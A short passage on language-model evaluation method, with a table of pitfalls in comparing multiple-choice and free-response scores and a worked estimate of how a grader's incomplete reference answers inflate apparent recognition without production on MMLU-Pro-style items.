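| Only true proposals | The model recognizes every fact | A model that always says yes scores 100% |
| No false proposals from the model itself | The model can catch its own mistakes | The four counts can't show this |
| Publishing only averages | Both formats measure the same thing | If 50 items were right only in each format, both scores would be 70% |

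Incomplete references have a large effect because they move items into the group that seems to show recognition without production. If the grader rejected a fifth of the right responses, the model produced 120 right answers, not 96. If the model selected these answers as reliably as the others, 22 or 23 of the 24 rejected answers would be among the 50 items that it seemed only to recognize. That leaves 80 answers it couldn't produce. It selected 27 or 28 of them, and guessing alone would give 20. Solving the same equation with these numbers gives about 10 answers that the model recognized but couldn't produce.

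A person can check for this by reading the model's free responses to those 50 items. Chandak and colleagues spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro response, so the check should take less than an hour.
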